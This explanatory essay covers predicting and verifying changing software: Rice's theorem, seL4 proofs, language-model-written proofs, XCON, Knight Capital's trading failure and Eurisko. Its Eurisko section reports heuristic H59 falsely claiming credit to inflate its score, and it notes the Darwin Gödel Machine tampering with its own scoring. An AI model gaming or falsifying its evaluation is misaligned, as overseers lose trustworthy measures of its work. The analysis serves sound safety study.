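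No checker can tell, for every program, whether it might run the pump against a closed valve. If one could, an engineer could use it to find out whether any program *P* stops on input *x*. The engineer would write a new program that runs *P* on *x*, with no access to the pump, and then, if *P* stops, turns the pump on without checking whether the valve is open. The new program could run the pump against a closed valve if and only if *P* stops, so the checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. A similar construction works for any other behaviour.

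Strictly, the theorem applies to idealised machines with unlimited memory. A checker could in principle go through every state of a real computer, but one kilobyte of memory has 2<sup>8192</sup> possible states, too many to check in practice.

The theorem rules out only a method that is right about every program, so a proof about one chosen program is still possible. The seL4 team could choose a program that suited proof. They avoided several features of C that make reasoning difficult, kept interrupts off except at a few points, and made 54 changes to the C code only to help the proof. An automatic checker can still be useful even if it sometimes answers "don't know".

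Rice's theorem applies to both fixed and self-modifying programs, since a self-modifying program can be described as a fixed one whose data change. It therefore gives no reason to think that self-modifying programs are less predictable. However, if a system can rewrite itself into any program, the theorem implies that an acceptance test that always reaches a verdict and never accepts an unsafe version must also reject some safe ones. The same is true of a test that requires a proof, as in the proposed Gödel machine. This limit does not apply to the pump controller, because the controller can only become one of a finite number of tables and its valve test is easy to apply to each change.

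### Proofs about code that changes

Self-modification makes proof harder because a proof covers a particular version of the code. If the code changes, some of the proof may no longer apply.

The seL4 developers had to revise their proof when they changed the kernel by hand. Adding an operation that bundled a short sequence of existing ones took a day, and adjusting the proof took less than a week. Introducing single-use permissions for replying to messages affected less than 5% of the code but took about a person-year to re-verify, because it broke assumptions that proofs about other parts of the kernel relied on. A kernel that made a change like that to itself every week would need about 52 person-years of proof work a year.

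seL4's developers could change any part of the kernel, but the kernel could not change itself, and a new version counted as verified only if it had a proof. Proving the link between the two specifications led to about 300 changes in the abstract one, and about half of all the changes at that stage concerned bugs in the design. Once the proof was complete, the developers no longer had to fix mistakes in the C code, though they could still add features.

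Code that changes while it runs is harder to prove correct, because conventional proof methods assume that a program's instructions stay the same. Cai, Shao and Vaynberg developed a method without this assumption in *Certified self-modifying code* (2007). They use "self-modifying" broadly, for any program that loads, generates or alters code as it runs, including the boot loader that starts a computer.

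One method for proving that self-modifying programs are correct treats instructions as data in memory. Suppose a program overwrites the instruction at address 100, replacing "add 1" with "add 2". A conventional proof assumes that the instruction at that address never changes. With this method, the prover must show which instruction is there each time the program jumps to address 100, and that it does what the rest of the program needs at that point. The prover must also show that writing to one part of memory leaves the code in other parts intact, since otherwise any write could invalidate the whole proof. The prover must therefore describe in advance any code the program might come to contain, either version by version or through a general description that every version satisfies.

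A proof can cover code that nobody has seen. Myreen's *Verified Just-In-Time Compiler on x86* verifies a compiler that translates programs into machine code while they run. The generated code depends on the program supplied, but the compiler stays fixed, and the proof covers all the code the compiler generates. Myreen also had to model the processor's instruction cache, a store of recently used instructions that may still hold the old version of an instruction after a program has overwritten it.

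This works because people understand the procedure that produces the new code well enough to reason about it. If a language model writes an agent's new code, nobody can currently give a comparable proof about everything the model might write. The alternative is to prove each new version correct before it runs, which was impractical for most software when proofs took experts years.

### Proofs written by a language model

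Language models have greatly reduced that effort. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that the company's model Claude had proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic carried out the project with Theorem, a formal methods company.

The specifications came from existing tests. Google's OSS-Fuzz project feeds open-source libraries huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether any cause a crash. Each library has one or more harnesses, small programs that pass these inputs to it. According to *Pre-QED* (2026), which examines the method, each library and harness were combined into a single program for RISC-V, a type of processor. A Claude agent then wrote a proof about that program in the language of Rocq, a proof assistant similar to Isabelle, and a small program at Rocq's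 core checked the proof.

Fuzzing tries a large sample of inputs, whereas the proofs cover every input below 64 megabytes. The proofs establish that the program exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed internal check (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points*, 2026). They total about 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026), which is more than anyone could read, but nobody needs to read them all. Kleppmann argued in *Prediction* (2025) that it does not matter if a language model writes nonsense in a proof, because the checker rejects it and the model has to try again.

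The checker determined whether a proof counted, so Claude could be quite unpredictable without weakening the guarantee, provided that it could not alter the checker or the specification. It could change its proof as often as necessary, and sometimes it patched the library first. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian-language news report, Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed. One of them, in the widely used library libexpat, was a buffer overflow, which attackers can often exploit. As with seL4, code that had done well in testing still contained many mistakes.

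The proofs concern compiled code, so they do not depend on a compiler being correct. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, gives this as a reason to verify compiled programs and adds that this approach works for any programming language. However, a proof about the RISC-V version of a library does not automatically apply to the version for x86 processors, which Leip notes are much more widely used. The proofs also do not cover programs that run several threads at once, libraries loaded while a program is running, or faulty hardware.

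A more serious limitation is that each harness uses its library in only one way, and *Pre-QED* shows that a proof can therefore hold while the library still has bugs. For instance, a harness might open, read and close one document, while the bug appears only when a program reads two documents in turn. For 29 libraries, *Pre-QED* offers broader harnesses that model every legal use of the library, and it presents proofs for these as an open challenge.

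Freedom from crashes is also a weak guarantee, since a compression library could return the wrong file without crashing. Claude proved more in some cases, including that the Linux kernel's version of the zlib compression software follows the published standard for its format. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, November 2026) described how AI agents at Google DeepMind had proved key security properties of the software behind the messaging app Signal. One is forward secrecy, which roughly means that someone who steals today's keys can't read past messages.

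### When the specification is wrong

A valid proof that a program meets its specification rules out failures caused by departing from that specification, if the proof's assumptions hold. The program can still fail to do what people wanted. For example, if the pump controller's only rule is never to run the pump while the valve is closed, a controller that never runs the pump meets the specification but lets the tank overflow.

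Klein and colleagues accept that their proof does not guarantee that the kernel's specification matches what users expect, and that a cynic might say it shows only that the kernel has the same bugs as its specification. They reply that the abstract specification is about a third as long as the C code when both are written in the same notation, and uses simpler concepts, so people are more likely to notice a mistake in it. Researchers can also prove that the specification has properties people want. The *seL4 whitepaper* describes later proofs that the kernel enforces security, although somebody still has to judge whether the definition of security is right.

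As proofs become easier to produce, more of the remaining risk lies in the specifications. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that the main difficulty has already moved from constructing proofs to choosing specifications, models and assumptions. The Signal proofs have about 6.5 million lines, but they rest on some 26,000 lines of specifications and processor descriptions that people have to trust. That is still a lot to read, and the proof checker can't determine whether it describes the right thing.

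Testing can reveal some of these mistakes. Anthropic's project also produced an interpreter for part of Python, with a proof that it follows a formal description of the standard interpreter's behavior. OpenNET reports that the two interpreters gave the same result on 99.95% of more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs. The roughly 850 disagreements were all known edge cases, presumably because the formal description did not match the standard interpreter exactly. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about formal verification but says that hearing a system is "formally verified" inspires little confidence, partly because people mean so many different things by it.

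People can write down most of what they want from a kernel or a file format. General-purpose language models have no such specification, so even if proofs were very easy to produce, they could cover only narrower properties of an agent built on one of these models, such as which files its scaffold (the ordinary code, prompts and tools around the model) allows it to change.

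## Rule-based systems that surprised their owners: XCON and Knight Capital

People can write every rule in a system and still be wrong about what it will do. Two well-documented examples are XCON, a program that Digital Equipment Corporation used from 1980 to work out how to assemble its computers, and an automated share-trading system that cost the American broker Knight Capital more than $460 million one morning in 2012. Neither system could change its own rules, and the people who changed them predicted the effects badly.

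### How XCON configured an order

Digital let its customers choose from a long list of parts, so most of the computers it sold were one of a kind. *R1* (McDermott, 1980) reports about 420 components for the VAX-11/780 alone, each with roughly eight relevant properties. Some orders lacked essential parts or combined parts that would not work together. Staff called technical editors checked each order and wrote instructions for assembling it. Digital had tried and failed several times to automate this work with conventional software. In December 1978, John McDermott, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, started work on a rule-based system that he called R1 and Digital called XCON.

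XCON had 772 if-then rules by April 1980 and a working memory that held facts about the order in progress. An interpreter applied the rules to the facts in a repeating cycle, and a draft web standard (W3C, 2009) defines such systems by the same cycle. The interpreter first finds every rule whose conditions fit the current facts, a step called matching. It then picks one of those rules, which is called conflict resolution, and carries out the rule's actions, which usually add, change or delete facts. The new facts may fit different rules, so the interpreter repeats the cycle until no rule matches or a rule stops it. In a sample of 20 orders, XCON averaged about 1,056 cycles per order.

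Several rules matched on almost every cycle. Often it made no difference which one the interpreter picked, such as when either of two spaces in a cabinet could be filled first. When it did matter, XCON relied heavily on a special-case strategy. If one rule matched all the facts that another did, plus at least one more, the interpreter chose the rule that matched more facts, on the assumption that somebody had written it for that particular situation.

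McDermott also divided the job into subtasks, such as assigning power supplies or laying out cables. Each subtask had about eight rules, which could match only while that subtask was active. One rule in each group had no other conditions and ended the subtask. Because it was the most general, it fired only when no other rule in the group matched.

While XCON worked on an order, it changed only its working memory. People had written its rules and interpreter, which stayed fixed, so XCON in use was a fully specified design. Engineers could change any rule or component description between orders.

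### Adding a rule

Here are simplified versions of three of XCON's rules for power supplies:

- **Supply rule:** if a module is in the cabinet with space for a power supply, and a supply is available, install the supply.
- **Adaptor rule:** if the module is an adaptor for peripheral devices, a supply is available and a regulator is available, install the supply and the regulator.
- **Missing-regulator rule:** if the module is an adaptor, a supply is available and the regulator is missing, add a regulator to the order.

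Suppose the program starts with only the supply rule and the adaptor rule. Working memory holds three facts: an adaptor is in the cabinet with space for a supply, a supply is available, and the regulator is missing. Only the supply rule matches. It installs the supply, which is then no longer available. Neither rule can match again, so the adaptor rule never fires and the adaptor is left without a regulator.

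A maintainer now adds the missing-regulator rule and leaves the other two alone. The same order runs differently:

| Cycle | Rules that match | Rule that fires | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Supply rule (2 facts), missing-regulator rule (3 facts) | Missing-regulator rule | A regulator becomes available |
| 2 | Supply rule (2 facts), adaptor rule (3 facts) | Adaptor rule | The supply and regulator go into the cabinet |
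| 3 | None | None | The interpreter moves on |

The adaptor rule now fires on an order where it never fired before, and the supply rule has stopped firing, although nobody edited either of them. The maintainer wanted that result here, but someone who read only the supply rule would still expect it to fire, because its conditions hold from the start. Predicting whether a rule will fire requires knowing every other rule that might match at the same time, and which facts earlier rules will have changed.

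In 1980, McDermott wrote that refining and extending a system built from such rules was "quite easy". When XCON made a mistake, he usually copied the rule responsible and added a condition to the copy, so that the copy applied in the situation the original had handled badly. He found that harmful side-effects were rare and mostly stayed within the same subtask.

### Expected and actual accuracy

XCON's accuracy was also hard to predict. The experts who taught McDermott the job assured him that they had told him everything relevant. When they saw the program's output, they asked how it could have done such things, and named conditions they thought obvious but had never mentioned. Between April and September 1979, the program grew from about 250 rules to 750.

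Digital then tested XCON formally. Six experts examined its output for 50 orders and found 12 mistakes. McDermott corrected the rules, and XCON configured those orders again without error. Of the next 300 or so orders, experts rejected nine. McDermott recalls in *The Formative Years* (1981) that people at Digital expected XCON would soon configure at least 90% of orders correctly.

From May to December 1980, factory staff filed problem reports on about 40% of orders. The reports fell fairly evenly into five groups: wrong component descriptions, wrong rules, missing rules, errors in typing the order, and cases where XCON was right and the person reporting was confused. About a fifth were therefore false alarms, and about two-fifths concerned the rules. If each report was about a different order, wrong or missing rules affected roughly 16% of orders, which would have been enough on its own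 to miss the 90% target.

McDermott's explanation was that XCON had processed only a tiny fraction of the possible orders. His earlier figures support this. In the sample of 20 orders, excluding rules that only printed the results, about a third of the rules fired on every order and another third never fired. A test on 50 orders would have exercised the common rules thoroughly, but many of the rare ones barely or not at all.

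The test had measured XCON fairly, but the program had also changed since then, and orders had become more complex. McDermott's group had rewritten XCON in a newer language, OPS5, and cut it to about 500 rules. In October, Digital's engineers extended it to a second model of computer.

By 1986, XCON had become accurate, and it was predictable in the sense that its error rate was known. According to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, it had processed 80,000 orders with an accuracy of 95–98%, and Digital estimated that it saved $25 million a year. If that accuracy held for all 80,000 orders, between 1,600 and 4,000 of the configurations were wrong.

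### Why XCON became hard to change

By the end of 1980, XCON had about 850 rules. *R1 And Beyond* (Polit, 1984), a Digital employee's account, gives a figure of 2,500. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reported that XCON had 6,200 rules after seven years and that about half of them changed every year, which is about 60 a week. Much of this change was unavoidable because Digital kept releasing new components, which changed the correct way to configure an order.

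Soloway and colleagues judged that XCON performed satisfactorily but was becoming harder to change. In other words, Digital could predict XCON's average accuracy better than it could predict the effect of an edit. Engineers could test an edited program on particular orders, but not on every order a customer might place.

One reason for the difficulty was the number of possible interactions, since 6,200 rules make about 19 million pairs. Dividing the rules into subtasks prevented most direct competition between them, but a rule could still affect a later subtask through the facts it left behind. The user guide for *RuleWorks*, another rule language, notes that every rule in an OPS5 program could potentially "see" and alter what was in working memory.

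Another was the way XCON had grown. McDermott found that adding knowledge one piece at a time left the rules "convoluted", with many narrow rules where one general rule would do. His 1980 rewrite cut about 150 rules by removing such redundancy and simplifying the program's strategies. He already suspected that the program would need another rewrite.

Digital had learned that it could not keep running the system as delivered. Its new maintainers each needed about three months to become proficient in OPS5, and Polit says the group needed about a year, and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon, before it could take over.

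### RIME and explicit control

Digital responded by developing RIME, a new rule language meant to make maintenance easier, and its engineers began using it to write a successor called XCON-in-RIME. In *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability*, Yen, Juang and MacGregor (1991) call maintaining the original a "nightmare" and trace much of the trouble in large rule-based systems to rules with no stated purpose. In the power supply example, the supply rule doesn't indicate that it is the fallback for modules with no special needs, so a maintainer has to work that out by reading the other rules.

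Yen and his co-authors also blame conflict resolution. OPS5 came with two built-in strategies, and programmers could choose between them but not write their own. The paper illustrates the problem with a standard exercise in which a monkey has to fetch bananas from the ceiling. One rule makes the monkey move a ladder under an object on the ceiling if its goal is to hold that object. A programmer then adds a rule that makes the monkey give up if the object is fixed in place, as a fan would be.

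The second rule is a special case of the first, but according to Yen and colleagues, OPS5 measured a rule's specificity by counting its condition elements. Both rules have two, one describing the goal and one describing the object, and "fixed" is just an extra detail inside the second element. When both rules match, it is therefore very hard to predict which will fire, and the monkey may fetch a ladder for the fan.

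Their alternative, CLASP, separates deciding what to do from deciding how to do it. A rule can only call a named operation, such as "climb up", and each operation has a set of methods for different situations. CLASP defines specificity by meaning instead of by counting. Method B is more specific than method A if both belong to the same operation and A applies in every case where B applies. Because the programmer has defined "fixed on" as a kind of "on", CLASP can work out that the fan method is more specific and choose it.

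Each operation also has a visible list of filters for choosing among methods. By default, CLASP first applies any preferences the programmer has declared, then keeps the most specific methods, and finally takes the one defined last. The programmer can inspect the ranking before running anything and notice if a new method is not the special case it was meant to be.

This makes the effect of an edit easier to forecast, although the last filter still settles some choices by the order in which people wrote the methods. It is uncertain whether the approach would have made XCON more predictable. Yen and colleagues had tried CLASP on a monkey problem with 2 rules and 14 methods, and were still reimplementing part of R1 to see how well it worked on a larger problem. Explicit control also can't supply a condition that nobody has thought of, and such missing conditions caused many of XCON's early mistakes.

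### Knight Capital's order router

At least in XCON's first year, a person checked its diagrams before technicians built anything from them, so most of its mistakes did little damage. Knight Capital's software sent orders to the stock market far too fast for anyone to check each one.

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. A router called SMARS received "parent" orders from other parts of the firm and split them into smaller "child" orders, which it sent to exchanges and other trading venues. SMARS was conventional code rather than a collection of independent rules like XCON's, but people had written all of its instructions too. The fullest account of SMARS's failure is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

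The trouble began with a feature called Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers in working order. A counter added up the shares bought or sold and stopped Power Peg's child orders once the parent order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the SMARS code. The move disabled the counter for Power Peg, but Knight did not retest the unused feature.

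In July 2012, Knight prepared SMARS for the New York Stock Exchange's new program for small investors' orders. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag (a yes-or-no marker on an order) that had once switched Power Peg on. From 27 July, Knight installed the new code in stages on its eight SMARS servers, but a technician missed one. Knight had no written procedure for installing code on SMARS and did not require a second technician to check the work, so nobody noticed that the eighth server still had Power Peg and lacked the new code.

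### One order on the eighth server

Suppose a small investor wants to buy 1,000 shares on the morning of 1 August. The order reaches SMARS with the flag set to "yes". On any of the seven updated servers, the flag starts the new code, which handles the order correctly, but on the eighth it starts Power Peg.

Suppose Power Peg is filling an investor's order for 1,000 shares by sending child orders for 100 shares each. After ten child orders have been filled, the investor's order is complete and the counter should stop the process. But the counter has been moved to where Power Peg can't use it, so the child orders continue. Another part of Knight's system has registered that the parent order is complete, but it doesn't pass this on to SMARS. From the eleventh child order onwards, Knight is buying unwanted shares for itself.

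Knight's faulty code processed 212 customer orders. In about 45 minutes, it made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, for more than 397 million shares, an average of nearly 19,000 trades and 1.9 million shares per order. Knight ended up holding about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and owing about $3.15 billion of shares it had not meant to sell. It lost over $460 million getting out of these positions.

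Between about 8:01 a.m. and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent a group of Knight staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". A separate batch of pre-market orders had triggered them. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, staff generally did not read them as they came in, and nobody acted on the warning.

Once trading started, senior staff saw a large position building in one of Knight's accounts. The account collected trades from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where the shares were coming from. The monitoring tool didn't show the account's limit or raise automatic alarms, and it lagged when trading was heavy.

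Knight's technicians then tried to repair the router while it was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. This made things worse because those servers still had the Power Peg code, and incoming orders with the flag now activated it there too. Reverting to a program's previous version is normally a cautious step, and it would probably have been harmless a week earlier, before incoming orders carried the flag with its new meaning.

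### What a complete specification would have prevented

Three different things went wrong at the two companies, and a better specification would have dealt with only some of them.

A complete specification would have helped most with interactions among rules. For XCON, it would have had to define the acceptable configurations for every possible order. With a proof that the rules met it, no unexpected combination of rules could have produced a bad configuration, provided the component descriptions and the order were correct. Nobody had such a specification, however. XCON was fully specified in the sense that people had written all its rules, but those rules were the most complete statement anyone had of how to configure a VAX, and there was little to check them against except experts' judgement. Writing a separate specification would have meant getting the same knowledge from the same people,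 who tended to remember a condition only when they saw it violated.

The specification might also have been wrong. One of the main reasons for building XCON was to add missing parts to incomplete orders. In July 1980, a factory manager complained about these additions. The factory's practice was to assemble what it could and ask the customer about the rest, so a diagram that included the missing parts was of no use to the assemblers. XCON had done what its designers intended, but they had to change it so that it could also configure incomplete orders without adding parts.

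A few partial requirements, such as "every adaptor has a regulator" or "no two panels occupy the same space", would have been much easier to write. A small program could have checked every finished configuration against them, regardless of which rules had fired.

Changes by human maintainers are a different problem, because a specification helps only if somebody checks each change against it. Even a one-sentence specification, that child orders must never trade more shares than the parent order specified, would have been enough to expose Knight's fault in 2005. Power Peg would have failed that test as soon as Knight moved the counter. But Knight would have had to test all the code that could still run, including code it didn't intend to use. An acceptance test is just as necessary when a program rewrites its own rules, as Eurisko did in the 1980s. Some 3,100 of XCON's rules changed each year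 to keep up with new products, so its specification would also have needed constant revision, and each revision could have introduced new mistakes.

The immediate cause of Knight's loss was that the eighth server was not running the system people at Knight believed it was. A perfect specification of the new code, with a proof that the code met it, would not have prevented the loss, because the new code worked. Knight would have needed a requirement for the whole installation, such as that all eight servers run the same version before trading starts, and someone to check it. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the incident.

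Knight had a similar but smaller failure in October 2011. After a weekend test of its disaster recovery, one of its trading desks kept using the test data when the market opened on Monday, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight added a check of the test data to a checklist and made some changes to that one system, but did not broadly review whether its other systems could send out erroneous orders. In its compliance reviews, it mostly confirmed that existing controls worked as intended, and did not consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. When the SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty, Daniel Hawke, one of its enforcement chiefs, said that brokers have to ask what would happen if each component of each system malfunctioned.

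A check on the orders leaving the router would have contained the damage even if nobody had understood the cause. It could have compared outgoing orders with incoming ones, or stopped trading when the firm's exposure grew too large. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but had not connected it to anything that could stop the orders. If the positions grew at a steady rate, they passed that limit in about a second.

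## Eurisko, a program that rewrote its own heuristics

While Digital's engineers were adding and rewriting XCON's rules by hand, Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, was working on Eurisko, a program that could write rules for itself. Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) describes the program, which could change the heuristics, or rules of thumb, that guided its own work.

Eurisko grew out of AM (Automated Mathematician), the subject of Lenat's 1976 doctoral thesis. AM started with 115 concepts from set theory and a few hundred heuristics, such as "if a concept has few examples, try a more general version of it". By combining and altering concepts, it arrived at whole numbers, arithmetic and primes. Johnson (1984) reports in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* that after about 200 discoveries, the share of worthwhile new concepts fell from 62.5% to less than 10%. Lenat's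 explanation was that AM had moved on to numbers, but its heuristics were suited to sets and it could not change them.

Lenat thought it would be straightforward to treat heuristics as one more subject for such a program to explore. Getting this to work took about six years.

### Heuristics stored as data

Eurisko stored its knowledge in units, which were records with named slots. The unit for "energy gun", a weapon in a war game, had slots for the kinds of weapon it belonged to, the damage it did and the person who created the entry. The unit also had a Worth, a number between 0 and 1,000 that started at 500. In simulated battles, ships could carry enough armour to be immune to energy guns, so ships that relied on these guns kept losing, and the gun's Worth fell to 100.

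Each heuristic was also a unit, with its conditions and actions in slots. Its Worth reflected how useful it had been so far, and Eurisko preferred heuristics with a higher Worth, other things being equal. Because heuristics were stored like everything else, any heuristic that could create or alter units could create or alter heuristics.

The program repeatedly chose a topic, took the most promising task from that topic's list, and ran the heuristics that seemed relevant. A task might be to find examples of a kind of number, or to generalise a particular heuristic. Eurisko could also define new kinds of slot and edit its own code, which was written in the programming language Lisp. At first, the heuristics could change any part of that code.

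In about 500 hours of work on mathematics, Eurisko considered a thousand new concepts, of which 200 proved interesting. Eleven of these were valuable heuristics. One was to search for a fast way to compute an inverse function before using it. Eurisko derived this from cases such as multiplication, which is quick to compute but whose inverse, finding all the ways to factorise a number, is slow. It found no powerful heuristics specific to set theory or number theory.

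### How H12 failed to generalise

A heuristic called H12 shows how Eurisko judged its own changes. Each heuristic had a quick test for whether it might be relevant to a task and a slower, more exact test for whether it was. Eurisko had used H12 many times. Another heuristic was to generalise any operator with a long record of success, and it applied to H12 because heuristics counted as operators. A third heuristic replaced the AND joining the conditions in H12's quick test with OR, which produced a new version, H12′.

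Suppose the quick test had been "the task concerns a function AND the function has known examples". Changing AND to OR would also let through functions without known examples and non-functions with them. If H12's actions need both conditions, the slower test will reject all these extra cases. H12′ failed in much this way. It passed its quick test far more often but was truly relevant no more often, and the new quick test took about as long as the old one.

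Eurisko deleted H12′ and wrote several new heuristics, each of which would have prevented the mistake. One banned replacing AND with OR in any condition of a heuristic, another banned generalising any quick test, and another banned changing the main connective in any slot. They ruled out very different sets of future changes, and most were probably too sweeping, so Eurisko gave each only some chance of being followed and recorded the results. The ban on replacing AND with OR became permanent, as did a variant of the ban on generalising quick tests.

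Nobody had predicted that H12′ would be useless. Eurisko ran it and used its performance to decide whether to keep it. The heuristics that survived were, in effect, predictions about future edits, based on how an earlier edit had turned out.

### The Traveller tournaments

Eurisko's best-known success was in the Trillion Credit Squadron tournament of the science-fiction game Traveller. Each player spent an imaginary trillion credits on a fleet of warships, following well over a hundred pages of rules. A ship had about 50 parameters with roughly ten possible values each, so there were about 10<sup>50</sup> possible designs for a single ship. A fleet could have up to 100 ships. Lenat, who had never played, entered 146 units describing the game.

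The game's designers had already concluded, from a mathematical model they built, that the best fleet was about 20 huge ships. Most players brought similar fleets, and Lenat gave Eurisko one to start from.

Eurisko changed the fleet at random, simulated battles between versions, and compared winners with losers. It proposed several possible design rules based on the differences and checked them against recorded battles. If more than one rule survived, it built fleets that each followed one rule and broke the others, and simulated battles between them. The surviving rules then guided further changes to the fleet.

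After some 10,000 simulated battles, Eurisko had a fleet of 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. In a typical tournament battle in 1981, Eurisko lost 15 ships and its opponent lost 5 in the first exchange of fire. After four exchanges, Eurisko had 46 ships left and its opponent had one.

The fleet also included a tiny, agile ship that almost nothing could hit. Eurisko had found this design through a simulated battle in which one side's only survivor was a lifeboat that the other side could not destroy. In the final, Lenat told his opponent that if Eurisko's fleet were losing, he could leave only this ship in the front line, repair the rest and in effect start again, as often as necessary. The opponent surrendered without fighting.

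The organisers changed several rules for 1982 and banned repairs to damaged ships. Johnson reports that they announced the final version only a week or so before the tournament, which in the previous year would have been too little time for Eurisko to find a winning design. But some of what it had learned was general enough to carry over, such as a heuristic that the best choice is usually nearly, but not quite, extreme. This time most of its ships were very fast and had no armour. Experienced players jeered at the fleet, as they had the year before, and it won again. The organisers then told Lenat that they would end the tournaments if he entered and won a third time, so he stopped competing.

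Lenat acknowledged that most of Eurisko's discoveries were "unrealistic loopholes" in the rules and had little to do with real naval design. For example, a hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 370 fell to 100 and a crew of 82 fell to 10. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them crews of 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough.

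The game's designers wrote every rule but, like XCON's maintainers, didn't foresee how the rules would interact. Eurisko's simulations predicted the tournament well because both used the same rules. The simulations would have been a poor guide to a real battle, where losing one crew member in a hundred doesn't depend on powers of ten.

### Who won the tournaments

After about every 12 hours of running time, Lenat went through Eurisko's results, removed heuristics he considered invalid or undesirable, and rewarded those he understood and liked. He credited the tournament win about 60% to himself and 40% to Eurisko, and said neither could have won alone. Because Lenat helped decide which heuristics Eurisko kept, the tournament results are weak evidence of what the program would have done unattended.

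*Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win with publicly-known techniques*, a forum post, suggests that the victory reveals more about the game than about Eurisko. Fleet design largely decided the battles, so perhaps anyone who simulated enough battles would have won. The post proposes testing this with ordinary machine learning and genetic programming, which breeds variants of programs and keeps the best, but it does not report a completed attempt. One commenter suspects that giving Eurisko even 40% of the credit was too generous, since Lenat had an interest in promoting it. Another suggests that most players, unlike Lenat, came to role-play rather than to win.

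The second victory is some evidence that Eurisko's heuristics mattered, because there was little time for a new search. But Lenat had also learned about the game by then, and his contribution is hard to separate from the program's.

For decades, other researchers could not check much of this because Lenat did not release the code. *Discovery Systems* (Haase, 1986) describes an attempt at MIT to rebuild what Haase called Lenat's "controversial" program. Haase had spent some hours using Eurisko, and the first version of his own program, Cyrano, copied most of Eurisko's control structure and representation and duplicated about half of AM's reported performance. This supports Lenat's general method but does not test the Traveller results.

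The original code turned up in November 2023, a few months after Lenat's death. In *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, White_Flame describes finding it in a Stanford archive, where a password had protected the files while Lenat was alive. Another enthusiast got it running with almost no changes, and seveno4's *EURISKO* gives instructions for running it. Reproducing the tournament fleets would be harder because they also depended on what Lenat removed and rewarded each morning.

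### H59 and the protected core

One of the first heuristics that Eurisko created, H59, quickly reached a Worth of nearly 999, close to the maximum. Lenat was excited but could not see why it was so valuable. After monitoring it carefully, he found that whenever the program made a new conjecture with a high Worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. In Johnson's slightly different version, the heuristic searched for the most valuable new concepts and entered itself as their creator. In both versions, it received credit for other heuristics' work and did nothing useful.

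For example, suppose heuristics A and B each produce a good conjecture. A and B each earn credit once, but H59 adds its name to both conjectures and earns credit twice. With hundreds of heuristics at work, H59 could soon outrank all of them.

Eurisko's heuristics had full access to its code, so they could alter any check added to confirm that a heuristic had contributed before its name went on the list. A heuristic that disabled the check could collect more credit, and the program would then rate that heuristic highly. A second check to guard the first would not help, because the heuristics could alter that too.

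Lenat found this kind of cheating particularly hard to prevent. He eventually added a small "meta-level" of code that the rest of the system could not modify. This worked for the same reason that the pump controller must not be able to modify the valve test.

H59 falsified the records used to calculate Worth but left the formula unchanged, so locking the formula alone would not have stopped it. The protected core would also have had to control what could write to the list of discoverers, or keep a separate record of which heuristic had produced what. Lenat gives few details of what he protected.

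The Darwin Gödel Machine, a modern coding agent, tampered with its own scoring, as Eurisko did. Keeping the scoring rule fixed also has a drawback. Cao and Yang (2026) argue in *Beyond Fixed Representations* that a fixed evaluator often can't reliably estimate the full value of a new concept, because part of that value appears only in later work that the concept makes possible.

A different failure occurred during what Lenat called a "daring but ill-advised experiment". Eurisko produced a heuristic for eliminating all machine-made heuristics on the grounds that they were terrible. This heuristic was itself machine-made, and Eurisko happened to choose it as one of the first to eliminate, which solved the problem.

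Lenat put this down to luck. If the program had worked through the others first, it could have lost every heuristic it had created and kept only those that people had written. Someone who had read the heuristic could have predicted its general effect, but would have needed to know the order of deletion to predict whether it would do serious damage. Protecting the scoring system would not have prevented this. A protected core would have needed to limit deletions or keep copies of deleted heuristics.

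### Why small pieces of code were easier to change

AM's concepts were usually a few lines of Lisp. For example, it defined a set of sets as a set whose members are all sets. Replacing "set" with "list" throughout gives a list of lists, which also makes sense. Lenat concluded that AM had succeeded largely because Lisp and mathematics are so closely related that small changes to the code often produced meaningful mathematics.

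In early versions of Eurisko, the same kinds of edit, applied to heuristics, almost always produced useless rules, or worse. Each heuristic had just two slots for code, IF and THEN, and many of these held more than a page. Lenat gradually divided the code among dozens of specialised slots. Many heuristics printed something at the end, for example, so he moved those instructions into a slot called ThenFinallyPrint. As the average amount of code in a slot fell from 60 lines to 3, edits began to produce a high percentage of good heuristics.

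Size mattered, but so did the type of slot, which indicated what the code in it was for. Code in the slot ThenDefineNewConcepts had a known format and purpose, and usually took about ten seconds for each unit it created. Lenat wrote that meaningful changes were almost never possible with large, opaque pieces of code, but that this knowledge made them possible "almost all the time". He admitted that his broader conclusions about automated discovery were somewhat circular, because he had drawn them from the same programs they were meant to explain.

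Eurisko's edits to its own Lisp code show what could go wrong without this structure. In Lisp, EQ checks whether two values are the same object in memory, while EQUAL checks whether they have the same contents. Eurisko correctly found that EQ is a faster special case of EQUAL, so it replaced EQUAL with EQ in parts of its code. A few of these changes improved the code, but most introduced bugs. Two separate copies of a list are EQUAL but not EQ, so any code that has to recognise copies would stop working.

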